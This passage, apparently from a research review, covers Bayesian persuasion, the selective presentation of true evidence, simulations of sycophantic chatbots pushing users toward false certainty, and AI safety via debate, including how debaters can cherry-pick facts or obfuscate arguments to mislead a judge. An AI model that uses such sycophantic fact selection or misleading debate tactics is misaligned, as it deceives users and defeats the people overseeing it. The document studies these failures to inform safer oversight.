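The prosecutor's plan works only because the prosecutor cannot change the result after seeing it. Lin and colleagues divide this commitment into three parts. The sender chooses a rule before learning the facts, tells the receiver what the rule is, and then follows it.

The plan fails if the prosecutor can't commit to it in advance. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, consider a prosecutor who already knows whether the defendant is guilty and may be vague but not lie. If a vague statement could win a conviction, the prosecutor would use it for every innocent defendant, rather than for three-sevenths of them, so the judge would have no reason to convict on it. The judge therefore convicts only on proof of guilt, and the conviction rate falls to 30%.

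Some institutions provide commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention the American rule that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, and medical journals' requirement that researchers register trials before enrolling patients. They also show that the sender need not be required to disclose the result if the receiver knows which investigation took place and can verify whatever the sender reports, because unravelling then makes hiding the result pointless.

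A sender who cannot commit can sometimes do just as well by exploiting details of each case. Suppose that each defendant has a score, that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that defendants are guilty if they score above 0.7. The prosecutor knows the score and can prove any true statement about it. For every defendant who scores at least 0.4, the prosecutor proves only that the score is at least 0.4. Half of these defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, and the conviction rate is again 60%. The prosecutor cannot make the same statement about an innocent defendant who scores 0.3, because it would be false. The score therefore determines which innocent defendants are convicted, which was left to chance in the original plan.

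Titova and Zhang prove that this is always possible when the receiver has two actions and the facts vary continuously. If there are instead many separate possibilities, each unlikely, the sender can come close.

With three or more actions, commitment may matter again. Shishkin and colleagues extend their example of a product with an add-on by letting the buyer take the product alone if its expected quality is at least 0.5. The seller earns 1 from selling both. If the product alone earns 0.5, the seller can do as well without commitment as with it. If it earns 0.6, the seller would like to group some products of quality above 0.75 with weaker ones, so that more buyers take the product alone. But without commitment, a seller who found that a product had quality 0.8 would prove it and sell the add-on too. Average profit is then only slightly lower, at about 0.609 instead of 0.613.

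Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender with full commitment gains at least as much as it could from any other form of communication with a rational receiver. So no prosecutor could persuade this judge to convict more than 60% of defendants, as long as she understood the prosecutor's strategy.

### How well the model fits language models

Language models rarely commit in this sense when they act as senders. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) notes that they usually speak after seeing the relevant information and cannot bind themselves to a rule that outsiders can verify. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, use Bayesian persuasion to design persuasion games for models. In their training set-up, however, the sending model sees the facts before it writes, and the receiving model isn't told what rule the sender follows. An operator could come closer to commitment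 by publishing its model's instructions for what to report, if users could check that the model followed them.

Language models fit the theory's description of a receiver only roughly. A model may have no settled prior, because the probability it gives can depend on the wording of the question. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes tests from 2024 in which models' predictions drifted when a Bayesian's would have stayed stable on average. These tests cast doubt on the theory's assumption that the receiver is Bayesian, but they involved no sender, so they don't show how far one could shift a model's beliefs.

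The closest evidence comes from *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), in which models weighed evidence in prosecution and defence cases. Large models' beliefs correlated moderately with the correct probabilities where these could be calculated. All the models departed from Bayes' rule in some ways, even when told to follow it.

The average-posterior constraint can serve as a test. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a model's initial belief predicts which way it will change its mind, which should be impossible for a Bayesian. If a model usually becomes more confident in claims it already thought likely, it is entrenching its beliefs rather than responding to evidence.

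Such a test would detect selection neglect only if a sender had chosen the evidence. In the ten-test example, if a naive buyer saw randomly chosen results, the buyer's average belief would match the share of good products. But the manufacturer can show four passes for 78% of products, and the naive buyer gives each of those an 83.5% chance of being good. The buyer's average belief across all products would then be at least 65%, although only half are good. An operator could likewise compare an AI judge's average belief, after it hears from senders, with the known share of true claims.

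De Clippel and Zhang show that the envelope method still works for many biased receivers, if the receiver's biased belief depends only on the prior and the correct posterior. The table applies this to the prosecutor example. In each case, the prosecutor knows the judge's bias and designs the best investigation given that bias.

| Judge | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes her mind | 0% | 70% |
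| Moves 80% of the way from the prior to the correct posterior | 55% | 75% |
| Bayesian | 60% | 70% |
| Gives the prior too little weight (uses the square root of the prior odds) | 76% | 54% |
| Believes whatever the prosecutor suggests | 100% | 30% |

The slightly stubborn judge does better than the Bayesian one because the prosecutor has to offer her stronger evidence. De Clippel and Zhang find the same for a shopper biased against a product. But a judge who moved less than two-sevenths of the way would lose this benefit, because she would acquit everyone.

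*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) finds that a sender can also gain by releasing information in two steps if the receiver gives the prior too little weight. For example, the prosecutor could begin with a message that contains no information. If the judge in the fourth row updates anyway, her estimate of the odds of guilt rises from 0.43 to 0.65, and the prosecutor can then raise the conviction rate from 76% to 87%. The same tactic would backfire with a judge who gave the prior too much weight.

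The envelope method does not apply to a receiver whose belief depends on wording, because de Clippel and Zhang's condition requires equally informative messages to have the same effect whatever their labels. The outcome then depends on whether the sender can predict the effect of the wording. Suppose that wording can move the judge's belief up or down by 10 percentage points. A prosecutor who knows which wording raises it can win convictions with evidence that warrants only a 40% probability of guilt. The conviction rate rises to 75%, and the judge is right in 55% of cases. If the shift is equally likely to go either way and the prosecutor cannot predict it, the best plan is to provide evidence that warrants 60%, which is enough to convict whichever way the shift goes. The conviction rate then falls to 50%, and the judge is right in 80% of cases. A sender who can try out many wordings on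 a copy of the receiving model is more like the prosecutor who can predict the shift.

The guarantee for an informed receiver therefore weakens gradually as the receiver's errors grow. If the judge's belief is always within 10 points of the correct one, she can choose the less likely verdict only when the evidence warrants a probability between 40% and 60%. Each such choice lowers her chance of being right by at most 20 points, so her accuracy cannot fall below 50%. If her belief is always within 1 point, her accuracy cannot fall below 68%. These limits hold whatever the source of the error, including a wrong model of the sender.

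## Simulations: reasoners fed true but chosen data

Unlike the prosecutor, who has one chance to persuade the judge, many senders return repeatedly with new facts, so a receiver's errors can build up. Researchers study this by feeding a simulated reasoner true data round by round and recording what it comes to believe.

### A propagandist with genuine studies

In 1954 the American tobacco industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed research favorable to the industry. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) built a model to test whether such a campaign could work without any false or flawed studies.

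In the model, scientists compare two treatments. Treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that it is either better or worse than A by that amount. In each round, every scientist who favours B tries it on some patients and shares the result with colleagues, and they all update by Bayes' rule. The rounds continue until either all the scientists are more than 99% sure that B is better or all of them favour A.

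Policymakers do no research but listen to some of the scientists. They start out doubting B. The propagandist sees every study and sends the policymakers all the ones in which B happened to do worse than A. Policymakers treat these like any other studies, so they are naive receivers.

Across a wide range of settings, the scientists reached the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. Weatherall and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and excluded the runs, at most about 10%, in which the scientists reached the wrong conclusion.

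If B works 55% of the time, 26% of ten-patient studies will still show fewer than five successes. Twenty scientists therefore give the propagandist about five such studies a round. Each has on average three more failures than successes, which makes about 16 surplus failures in total. An average study from a scientist has one surplus success, so a policymaker must listen to at least 16 of the 20 scientists to drift towards the truth. The table gives the same calculation for other settings.

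| Success rate of B | Patients per study | Scientists a policymaker must hear, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 | 16 |
| 60% | 10 | 5 |
| 55% | 100 | 2 |

The simulations showed the same pattern. Policymakers were harder to mislead when they listened to more scientists, when B was clearly better, and when studies were large, because large studies seldom point the wrong way by chance.

Adding scientists to the field often made policymakers' beliefs less accurate. A policymaker who listens to ten scientists will move towards the truth if the field has only those ten, but towards error if it has twenty, because the other ten give the propagandist more studies to choose from. A long scientific debate also hurt policymakers whenever the propagandist influenced them more than the scientists did, since each round brought more selected studies. Earlier simulations had found that slow agreement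 can help scientists by stopping them from settling too soon on a wrong answer.

The propagandist gets some of its power from repetition, because a policymaker may hear of a study from both the scientist who ran it and the propagandist, and count it twice. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the results were similar but the propagandist was weaker, especially against policymakers who listened to many scientists. In the example above, a policymaker who counted each study once would need to hear nine scientists instead of 16.

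The propagandist can also run studies and publish only the favourable ones. The best plan is to make each study as small as possible. With 1,000 patients, a single large study of B would favour A less than once in a thousand times, but if each patient were a separate study, B would fail in about 450 of them, and the propagandist could publish those. Even so, Weatherall and colleagues conclude that sharing other people's studies is often more effective, particularly when the field is large and the question is hard, and it costs almost nothing.

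An informed policymaker could judge the same evidence much more accurately. If the propagandist shares five ten-patient studies with 17 successes among the 50 patients, a naive policymaker who began undecided would put the odds at 25 to 1 against B. An informed policymaker knows that there were twenty studies and that the propagandist shares every unfavourable one, and so would infer that B succeeded in at least half the patients in each of the other fifteen. The correct odds are then 16 to 1 in favour of B. As with the ten product tests, this correction requires knowing how many studies there were. Weatherall and colleagues leave such corrections to future work, and warn that some reasonable-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources have led simulated groups into lasting disagreement.

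They also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one study for each side in every round. Policymakers who relied on this journalist still moved towards the truth, but in many settings they did so much more slowly than those who saw two randomly chosen studies. With ten-patient studies and a 55% success rate, studies favouring B outnumber those favouring A by almost two to one, but the journalist reports equal numbers of each, so policymakers learn about a quarter as fast as they would from random pairs. Balanced coverage can therefore mislead people about the evidence even when the journalist isn't trying to persuade them.

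### A chatbot that picks agreeable facts

The propagandist wants policymakers to believe one particular thing. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) instead models the sender as a sycophantic chatbot, which tends to validate what its user has said beyond what the evidence warrants. One version, the "factual sycophant", can report only true facts.

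The conversation concerns a claim that is true, such as "vaccines are safe". The user begins at 50%, and each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. If she thinks the claim is 70% likely, there is a 70% chance that she speaks in its favour.
2. The bot draws two new facts. Each supports the claim with probability 3/5 if the claim is true and 2/5 if it is false.
3. The bot reports one of them. An impartial bot picks at random, while a factual sycophant picks one that supports the opinion the user has just voiced, if it can.
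4. The user updates by Bayes' rule. A naive user assumes that the bot is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues varied how often the bot was sycophantic, from never to always. For each setting they simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted those in which the user became at least 99% sure the claim was false.

In a round where the user voices doubt about the claim, an impartial bot reports a fact against it with probability 0.40. A factual sycophant reports a fact against the claim unless both facts support it, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the sycophant's probability is 0.64. If the user speaks in favour of the claim, the sycophant reports a supporting fact with probability 0.84, compared with 0.60 for the impartial bot.

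If the bot is always sycophantic and the user gives the claim a probability p, the probability that she hears a supporting fact is therefore

0.84p + 0.36(1 − p) = 0.36 + 0.48p

At her starting belief of 50%, this probability is 0.60, the same as with an impartial bot. The difference appears after some bad luck. Each supporting fact multiplies the naive user's odds by 1.5 and each contrary fact divides them by 1.5, so her log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) move up or down by equal steps. They drift towards the truth when supporting facts are more likely than contrary ones, which is the case when her belief p is above 0.14/0.48, or about 29%. Below that, they drift towards error. Three more contrary facts than supporting ones take her from 50% to 23%, and from there the bot's choices tend to push her further from the truth.

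A bot that is sycophantic half the time lowers the tipping point to about 8%. If a bot is sycophantic in fewer than 42% of rounds, there is no tipping point, and even a user who is nearly sure of the falsehood will tend to recover. But she recovers more slowly than she would with an impartial bot, so she has more time to be harmed by bad luck.

The naive user becomes 99% sure of the falsehood only after hearing twelve more facts for it than against it. With these settings, that happens in about 0.8% of conversations with an impartial bot and about 15% of those with a constant factual sycophant. The table summarises the simulations, including those with a bot that may invent facts. An informed user knows that the bot may be sycophantic and estimates how often as the conversation goes on.

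| Bot | Naive user: false certainty | Informed user: false certainty |
|---|---|---|
| May invent facts | Rises with sycophancy, reaching 50% when it is constant | Much rarer, but above the impartial level when 10–50% of replies are sycophantic |
| Reports only true facts | Rises more slowly, but above the impartial level even at 10% sycophancy | Much rarer, but above the impartial level from 20% sycophancy upwards |

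Restricting the bot to true facts and informing the user both help, but the informed user did worse with the factual bot than with the inventing one. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selection among true facts is harder to detect. A bot that always invents what it needs agrees with the user every time, so she soon detects it, whereas a factual sycophant must sometimes contradict her. Another reason is that selected facts still carry information about the claim, so it makes sense for her to keep listening. Invented facts carry none, so a user who detects them stops updating and stays near 50%.

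### Why knowledge helps but does not end the harm

A user who knew that the bot was always a factual sycophant would read its reports differently. If she voiced doubt and heard a fact against the claim, she would multiply her odds by 0.64/0.84, or 0.76, rather than the naive user's 0.67. If she voiced doubt and heard a supporting fact anyway, she would know both facts supported the claim and multiply her odds by 2.25 rather than 1.5. On average she would learn slightly faster than from an impartial bot. Here too, selection can help a receiver who knows the rule, as Di Tillio and colleagues proved for samples.

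The informed user in the simulations does not know how often the bot is sycophantic. A series of agreeable facts could mean that the bot is choosing them to please her, or that most facts support her view. She sometimes discounts the bot's facts too little, and an unlucky series of them can then make her certain of something false.

Chandra and colleagues compare their finding to the prosecutor's success in Bayesian persuasion. The finding is consistent with the earlier result that an informed receiver is not harmed on average, because the two results make different comparisons and count different outcomes. The earlier result compares listening to the sender with ignoring the sender, and counts correct beliefs as well as mistaken ones. The simulations compare a sycophantic bot with an impartial one, and count only false certainties. A user who ignored the bot would never become certain of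 a falsehood, but she would also stay at 50%.

Correct updating also limits the harm. Take 10,000 conversations about true claims and 10,000 about false ones. If the user's probabilities are right, then when she becomes 99% sure that a claim is false, she will be correct at least 99 times for every time she is wrong. She can be correct at most 10,000 times, so she is wrong at most 101 times, or in about 1% of the conversations about true claims. Because she is unsure how sycophantic the bot is, this limit applies to her average over the sycophancy rates she considers possible, and her error rate can be higher at some of them if it is lower at others. Even a small increase could matter in practice, since a tenth of a percentage point among a billion users is a million people.

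*The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) adds to the model a second person who talks with the user afterwards and trusts her. When a naive user had spent 50 rounds with a bot that always validated her and could invent facts, her listener's belief in the truth ended up 11.4 percentage points lower, on average, than if the bot had been impartial. Restricting the bot to true facts reduced the gap to 1.6 points.

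Konigsberg also found that when the bot could invent facts, informed users passed on nearly as much distortion as naive ones, though fewer than 0.2% of informed users became falsely certain. The distortion measure counts listeners who learn nothing as well as those who learn something false. An informed user who has detected constant sycophancy keeps her belief near 50%, and in this model her reports then favour each side equally often, so her listener mostly fails to learn the truth rather than learning something false.

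Real conversations that end badly involve much more than selected truths. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. The study included only people who reported harm, so the logs cannot show how often sycophancy leads to harm, or how much true facts alone contributed.

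### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths study a chatbot that takes the user's guess and produces examples that would be typical if the guess were right. They prove that a user who mistakes these for examples drawn from the world will, on average, get no closer to the truth.

Let p(h) be the user's probability for each hypothesis h. She picks a hypothesis h* with probability p(h*) and tells the chatbot, which produces data d with probability p(d | h*). Averaged over the guesses she might state, the probability of seeing d is

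Σ p(d | h*) p(h*)

This is exactly the probability she already gave to seeing d, and it is also the denominator of Bayes' rule. When Batista and Griffiths average her updated belief over all the data she might see, the two terms cancel:

average of p(h | d) = Σ [p(d | h) p(h) / p(d)] × p(d) = p(h)

The world never enters the calculation, because the data depend only on what she already believes.

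Her confidence still changes. If she gives a claim a probability of 30%, and each item of data favours the claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false, the chatbot will produce a supporting item with probability 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46. A supporting item would raise her belief to 39% and a contrary item would lower it to 22%, so on average it would stay at 30%. If she restates her view in every round, choosing it according to her current belief, she will eventually approach certainty. Out of 100 such users, about 30 will become sure that the claim is true and 70 that it is false, whatever the truth is. A factual sycophant does less damage because it draws on real facts, so the truth still affects what the user hears.

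Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and their confidence in it, then received another sequence from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The chatbot had different instructions for different groups.

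| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In another group, the chatbot had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about choosing sequences, and 11.8% found the rule.

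The confirming chatbot misled people with valid examples. If someone guessed "even numbers going up by two", it might offer 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the true rule. The even numbers up to 20 can form 1,000 three-number sequences, counting different orders and repeats, but only eight of these go up by two. Someone who thought 8-10-12 was a random example would therefore be right to treat it as 125 times more likely under the guess than under the true rule. They would learn nothing from it if they knew the chatbot had chosen it to fit the guess.

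The large gap between random examples and the default chatbot is the clearest result, although Batista and Griffiths had not listed that comparison among their main predictions. More people in the random group left before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, against 1.8% in the confirming group). Dropouts could not explain the whole gap in discovery, because the random group would still be ahead even if every participant without a final guess had been in it and failed. The evidence that confirming examples are worse than contradicting ones is weaker, because the difference in discovery was not statistically significant. The confirming group did become more confident, while the contradicted group became much less confident.

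The puzzle was abstract and low-stakes, and the typical participant finished in about five minutes. It also suits the theory unusually well, because the most tempting guesses are narrower versions of the true rule, so valid examples can keep confirming them. A wrong guess that conflicted with the true rule would be harder to support with valid examples.

### From simulated reasoners to AI receivers

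The policymakers and chatbot users in these studies are modeled with equations, and the puzzle-solvers are people, so no study tests a language model as the receiver. The simulations show what happens if a receiver treats chosen facts as a fair sample, but not whether a language model would do so.

Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That claim is too strong for the naive user, because someone who responds less to each fact can be safer. With a constant factual sycophant, a user whose log-odds moved half as far on each fact would need five surplus contrary facts, rather than three, to pass the tipping point, and 23 rather than 12 to become 99% sure of the falsehood. A language model might likewise do better than the naive user if it responds less to evidence, or worse if a confident tone sways it. The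 percentages also depend on the chosen settings, and The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* cautions that the model reduces complex beliefs to a single yes-or-no question.

The feedback loop may transfer more readily, because it only requires the receiver's current view to influence which facts arrive next. Batista and Griffiths cite research showing that people search for phrases such as "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects", and that search engines return matching results. An AI research agent that writes its queries from its working hypothesis could create the same loop. The search engine would then act like the factual sycophant, and the agent could grow more confident in a wrong hypothesis even if every page it read was accurate.

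## Theory: debate when each side picks its facts

A research agent caught in this loop has nobody to point out the pages it missed. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to point them out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems whose answers are too complex for people to check directly.

### Why a false claim is easy to attack

In a debate, two AI systems see the same question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most useful true information. One wins only if the other loses, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this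 holds in a particular setting.

Counting prime numbers shows why it might. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 26. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range. If she correctly gives 15 for the numbers up to 50, she has to claim 11 for the rest, where there are only 10. Her opponent, Bob, picks that half, and she splits it again. After about seven splits, she is left claiming that a single number, such as 91, is prime, and the judge can check that 91 is 7 × 13 without having to count the primes.

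Irving and colleagues prove that a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation could settle any problem in a large class called PSPACE by hearing a debate between perfect debaters. The same judge checking one system's answer, with no opponent, could settle only problems in NP, which researchers believe is a much smaller class.

### A misleading fact has no false step

Bob wins the argument about primes because a false total must have a false part. Suppose Alice argues for the product in the ten-test example and cites its four passes. Bob has no false statement to attack, because all four passes are genuine. He has to supply the six failures, and the judge has to weigh them against the passes.

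Irving and colleagues recognise that arguments built from many weak pieces of evidence are difficult for debate. A debater normally needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, which keeps debates short, but refuting one weak point among many proves little. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstates it. This would not stop debaters from selecting which evidence to present, because Alice could correctly say that each pass multiplies the odds by 1.5, and Bob would have no overstatement to attack.

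Irving and colleagues also make a more useful suggestion, in which one debater summarises all the evidence and the other may challenge any part of the summary. If Alice has to say how many tests the laboratory ran and how many the product passed, she can't hide the failures without lying. They say this procedure works perfectly when the judge can combine the evidence by a simple operation such as addition, but they are unsure about other cases. Large data sets also make debates longer, because the debaters have to split the data into smaller and smaller groups, which the judge must be able to understand.

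Their closest discussion of cherry-picking concerns simulations that involve chance. A dishonest debater could choose the random events so that each looks plausible but the final outcome is extremely unlikely. The opponent could reply with another plausible run that ends differently. But a dishonest debater could use the same reply against a typical run.

### When competition reveals the truth

Economists had studied a similar question decades earlier. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when competition brings out all the relevant facts if the parties can prove what they say. A sophisticated receiver who knows enough about the subject and the parties' aims may not need competition, because unravelling can bring out the facts without it. For a less sophisticated receiver, competition is not enough in general, but it can be if the parties'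 interests are sufficiently opposed or if the receiver is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. In other settings the receiver needs both competition and scepticism.

The central condition, as Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, is that whatever the truth is, some sender must want it known. Suppose a manufacturer wants a buyer's estimate of quality to be high, a rival wants it to be low, and both can prove the exact quality. The rival gains by proving the truth if the estimate is too high, and the manufacturer gains by proving it if the estimate is too low. No false estimate can last, even if the buyer never thinks about either company's motives.

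The condition fails when the senders prefer the same mistake. Two cigarette makers compete over which brand a smoker buys, but neither gains by proving that smoking causes cancer. When senders do disagree, Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, found that "surprisingly little" proof can be enough for the receiver to reach correct conclusions, even if the receiver knows only that the senders have conflicting preferences.

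Even a naive receiver can reach the right answer when both sides select their evidence. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, model a naive jury with prior biases. The jury still reaches the decision it would make with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

The two sides' selections can cancel out. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time, but the jury doesn't know this. The plaintiff pays for tosses and shows the jury only the heads, while the defendant pays for tosses and shows only the tails. The jury's estimate is the share of heads among the results it sees, and each side wants to move that estimate as far as possible in its favor. A head takes 1.33 tosses on average and a tail takes four, so a tail costs three times as much. If each side keeps tossing until another result would cost more than it gains, the jury sees three heads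 for every tail and correctly estimates 75%. This result depends on the two sides having equal stakes and paying the same price per toss. If the defendant pays half as much per toss as the plaintiff, the estimate falls to 60%.

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) treat debate as a way for a listener to extract information from two informed opponents. In the earlier example, a claim has five aspects and deserves acceptance if at least three are favourable. A listener who could hear two aspects from a single speaker had to make at least four mistakes in 32 cases. In a debate, a supporter shows one favourable aspect and an opponent may reply with one unfavourable aspect. If any reply could defeat the claim, the opponent would defeat 15 of the 16 deserving claims. The listener does much better by letting only certain replies defeat the claim.

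| Aspect the supporter shows | Replies that defeat the claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

This rule leads to only three mistakes. The listener wrongly accepts claims whose only favourable aspects are 1 and 2, or 3 and 4, and wrongly rejects the claim whose favourable aspects are 1, 3 and 5. The listener still hears at most two facts, but can now also learn from the opponent's failure to give a good reply.

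### Feature debates

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) built a model of AI debate in which every statement is true. The model extends an experiment by Irving and colleagues in which debaters revealed pixels of an image.

In this model, the world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The answer to the question is a number that depends on some of these features, such as the probability that a claim is true. Both debaters know every feature, and each gives an answer. In each of N rounds, each debater reveals one feature, so the judge sees 2N in total. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies because an opponent could point one out and the judge could check it.

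The judge starts with accurate probabilities but is a naive receiver. If the judge's final estimate is e and the debaters' answers are a₁ and a₂, the first debater's reward is

|e − a₂| − |e − a₁|

and the second debater's is the negative of this. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's estimate wins, whether or not that estimate is right.

If the answer depends on no more than N features, the debate reaches the correct answer, because either debater could reveal all of them alone. If it depends on even one more, the result can be as wrong as possible. For some questions, the average error is one-half.

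For example, suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten of its bolts are sound. All ten are sound, but the judge thinks each is equally likely to be sound or unsound. The debate has five rounds. One debater shows the judge five sound bolts, while the other reveals five facts about the paint. The judge gives each of the five unseen bolts a 50% chance of being sound, so the probability that the bridge is safe is (1/2)^5, or about 3%. Both debaters can predict this, so each does best to answer "3%" from the start, though both know the bridge is safe.

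An informed judge would get this right, because the second debater knew about every bolt and would have shown an unsound one if one existed. The facts about the paint are therefore evidence that the bridge is safe. The judge in this example errs because of selection neglect as well as the shortage of time.

Debate does better when each fact is a separate piece of evidence, as in the ten-test example. Each debater then shows the strongest facts for one side, and the judge's error depends on how much evidence each side has not shown. The table shows what a naive judge would conclude about the product that passed four tests and failed six. A manufacturer with no more passes to show presents something irrelevant instead.

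| Facts shown | Judge's probability that the product is good |
|---|---|
| Four passes, with no opponent | 83.5% |
| One to four from each side | 50% |
| Five from each side | 40% |
| Six from each side | 31% |

A short debate removes most of the manufacturer's advantage but makes the evidence look evenly balanced, much as the fair-minded journalist did in Weatherall and colleagues' simulations. The remaining error can be large. If the product had passed 40 of 100 tests, a judge who heard four facts from each side would still put the probability that it is good at 50%, while the probability based on the full results would be about 0.03%.

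A judge who knows the size of the evidence pool can at least bound this error. If debaters show their strongest evidence first, no hidden fact can be stronger than the last one each side showed. After four facts from each side in the ten-test example, two tests remain hidden, so the judge knows that the full results warrant a probability between 31% and 69%.

Kovařík and Carey also suggest that if the result would change a lot when the debaters speak in the opposite order, the debate is probably far from the truth. However, a stable result doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the judge in the bridge example would reach 3% in either order.

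The debaters in Kovařík and Carey's model cannot make general claims, which the two think may be critical to the success of real debates. If they could, the honest debater could say, "All ten bolts are sound, and my opponent cannot show you one that isn't." This would draw even a naive judge's attention to the opponent's failure to show an unsound bolt.

### Arguments too long to check

Debates about general claims face a separate problem, obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into so many steps that neither debater can find the flaw, even though the honest one may know that the conclusion is wrong.

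Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, and supports this by claiming that neither half of the range where factors could lie contains one. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime. But to say which half contains a factor, he may have to find one, and that can take far too long even for a powerful computer. In the debate about primes up to 100, by contrast, Bob could easily count the primes in each half.

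In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a solution. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into steps. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each step is true but does not have to find the flaw. The prover then picks a step and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step.

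For example, suppose an argument works only if all 100 of its steps are true and, as far as either debater can tell, each step has an independent 1% chance of being false. The estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being true, and the prover can't identify any step that should have a different number. The probability that all 100 are true is then only 37%, so the argument fails.

Under this method, an honest estimator can defeat a false claim with computing power comparable to the prover's. But an honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion barely changes in probability when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. A chain of 100 steps is not stable. If each step has a probability of 99.99%, the conclusion has a probability of 99%, but if the estimator lowers each step to 99%, the conclusion falls to 37%. The method therefore requires true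 claims to have stable arguments, and some may not.

Neither the obfuscated-arguments problem nor this solution covers cherry-picking of true evidence. An obfuscated argument contains a false step that nobody can find, while every step in a cherry-picked argument may be true. Prover-estimator debate is designed to reach the answer the judge would give after learning whether each step is true. If the steps are true statements such as "the product passed test 2" and "the product passed test 5", the estimator should give each a probability near 100%. A judge with selection neglect would still conclude that the product is good. The method could help if the prover also had to claim that these results were typical of all the tests, because the estimator could then give that claim a low probability.

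### Odd and even numbers of debaters

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, November 2026) explicitly models a judge with selection neglect. Several AI systems know the right answer and choose, one after another, which answer to defend. Each mainly wants the judge to pick the answer it defends. If they all choose the same answer, the judge has to accept it without a debate.

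Suppose the truth is slightly easier to support than a falsehood, but the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. With an even number of debaters, all tell the truth, because the truth would win a tie. With an odd number, there can be no tie, so the truth's slight advantage never matters and all defend the falsehood. If the truth is slightly harder to support and the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be right, they tell the truth when their number is odd but not when it is even.

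The assumptions are very strong. There are only two possible answers, every system can always find evidence for either, and each perfectly predicts what later systems will do. The result suggests that adding debaters may not help a naive judge, but it is not a guide to how many to use.

### What an opponent needs

An opponent can correct selective evidence only if it has access to the same pool of evidence. If the manufacturer's opponent had found only three of the six failures, a naive judge who heard these and the four passes would end up at 60%. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, point out that most earlier theories, including Milgrom and Roberts', assume that informed senders all have the same information. They study senders who each have separate evidence and may have none. If disclosure is free, each sender hides the same evidence it would have hidden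 without a rival, so the receiver gains the rival's evidence but no extra disclosure from the first sender.

If disclosure is costly, a rival can make the first sender reveal less. When a sender's evidence is only just worth the cost of disclosing, the truth is better for its side than silence would suggest. The sender expects the rival's evidence to move the receiver towards the truth on average, so it has less reason to pay for disclosure itself. Kartik and colleagues show that the receiver can end up worse off with two opposed senders than with one. If hiding evidence is costly instead, a rival can make the first sender reveal more, so penalties for concealment make competition between senders more useful. Honda faced such a penalty in 2015, when American regulators fined it $70 million for failing to report death and injury claims.

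The opponent also needs enough turns to reply. Kovařík and Carey describe facts that look damaging until someone supplies another fact. In the bridge example, a debater might truthfully say that one bolt came from a recalled batch, and the opponent would have to use a turn to show that the bolt had since passed inspection. Some misleading facts take several replies to explain, so a debater with a supply of them can use up the opponent's turns even when both sides get the same number.

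Finally, the judge must be able to weigh the reply. A naive judge can do this if the debaters have revealed every relevant fact and the judge knows how to combine them. If the debate ends before then, the judge has to consider why each side chose the facts it did. Kovařík and Carey suggest a second debate about whether a debater has argued fairly, but they warn that this question may be harder to judge than the original one.

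## Experiments: debates before AI and human judges

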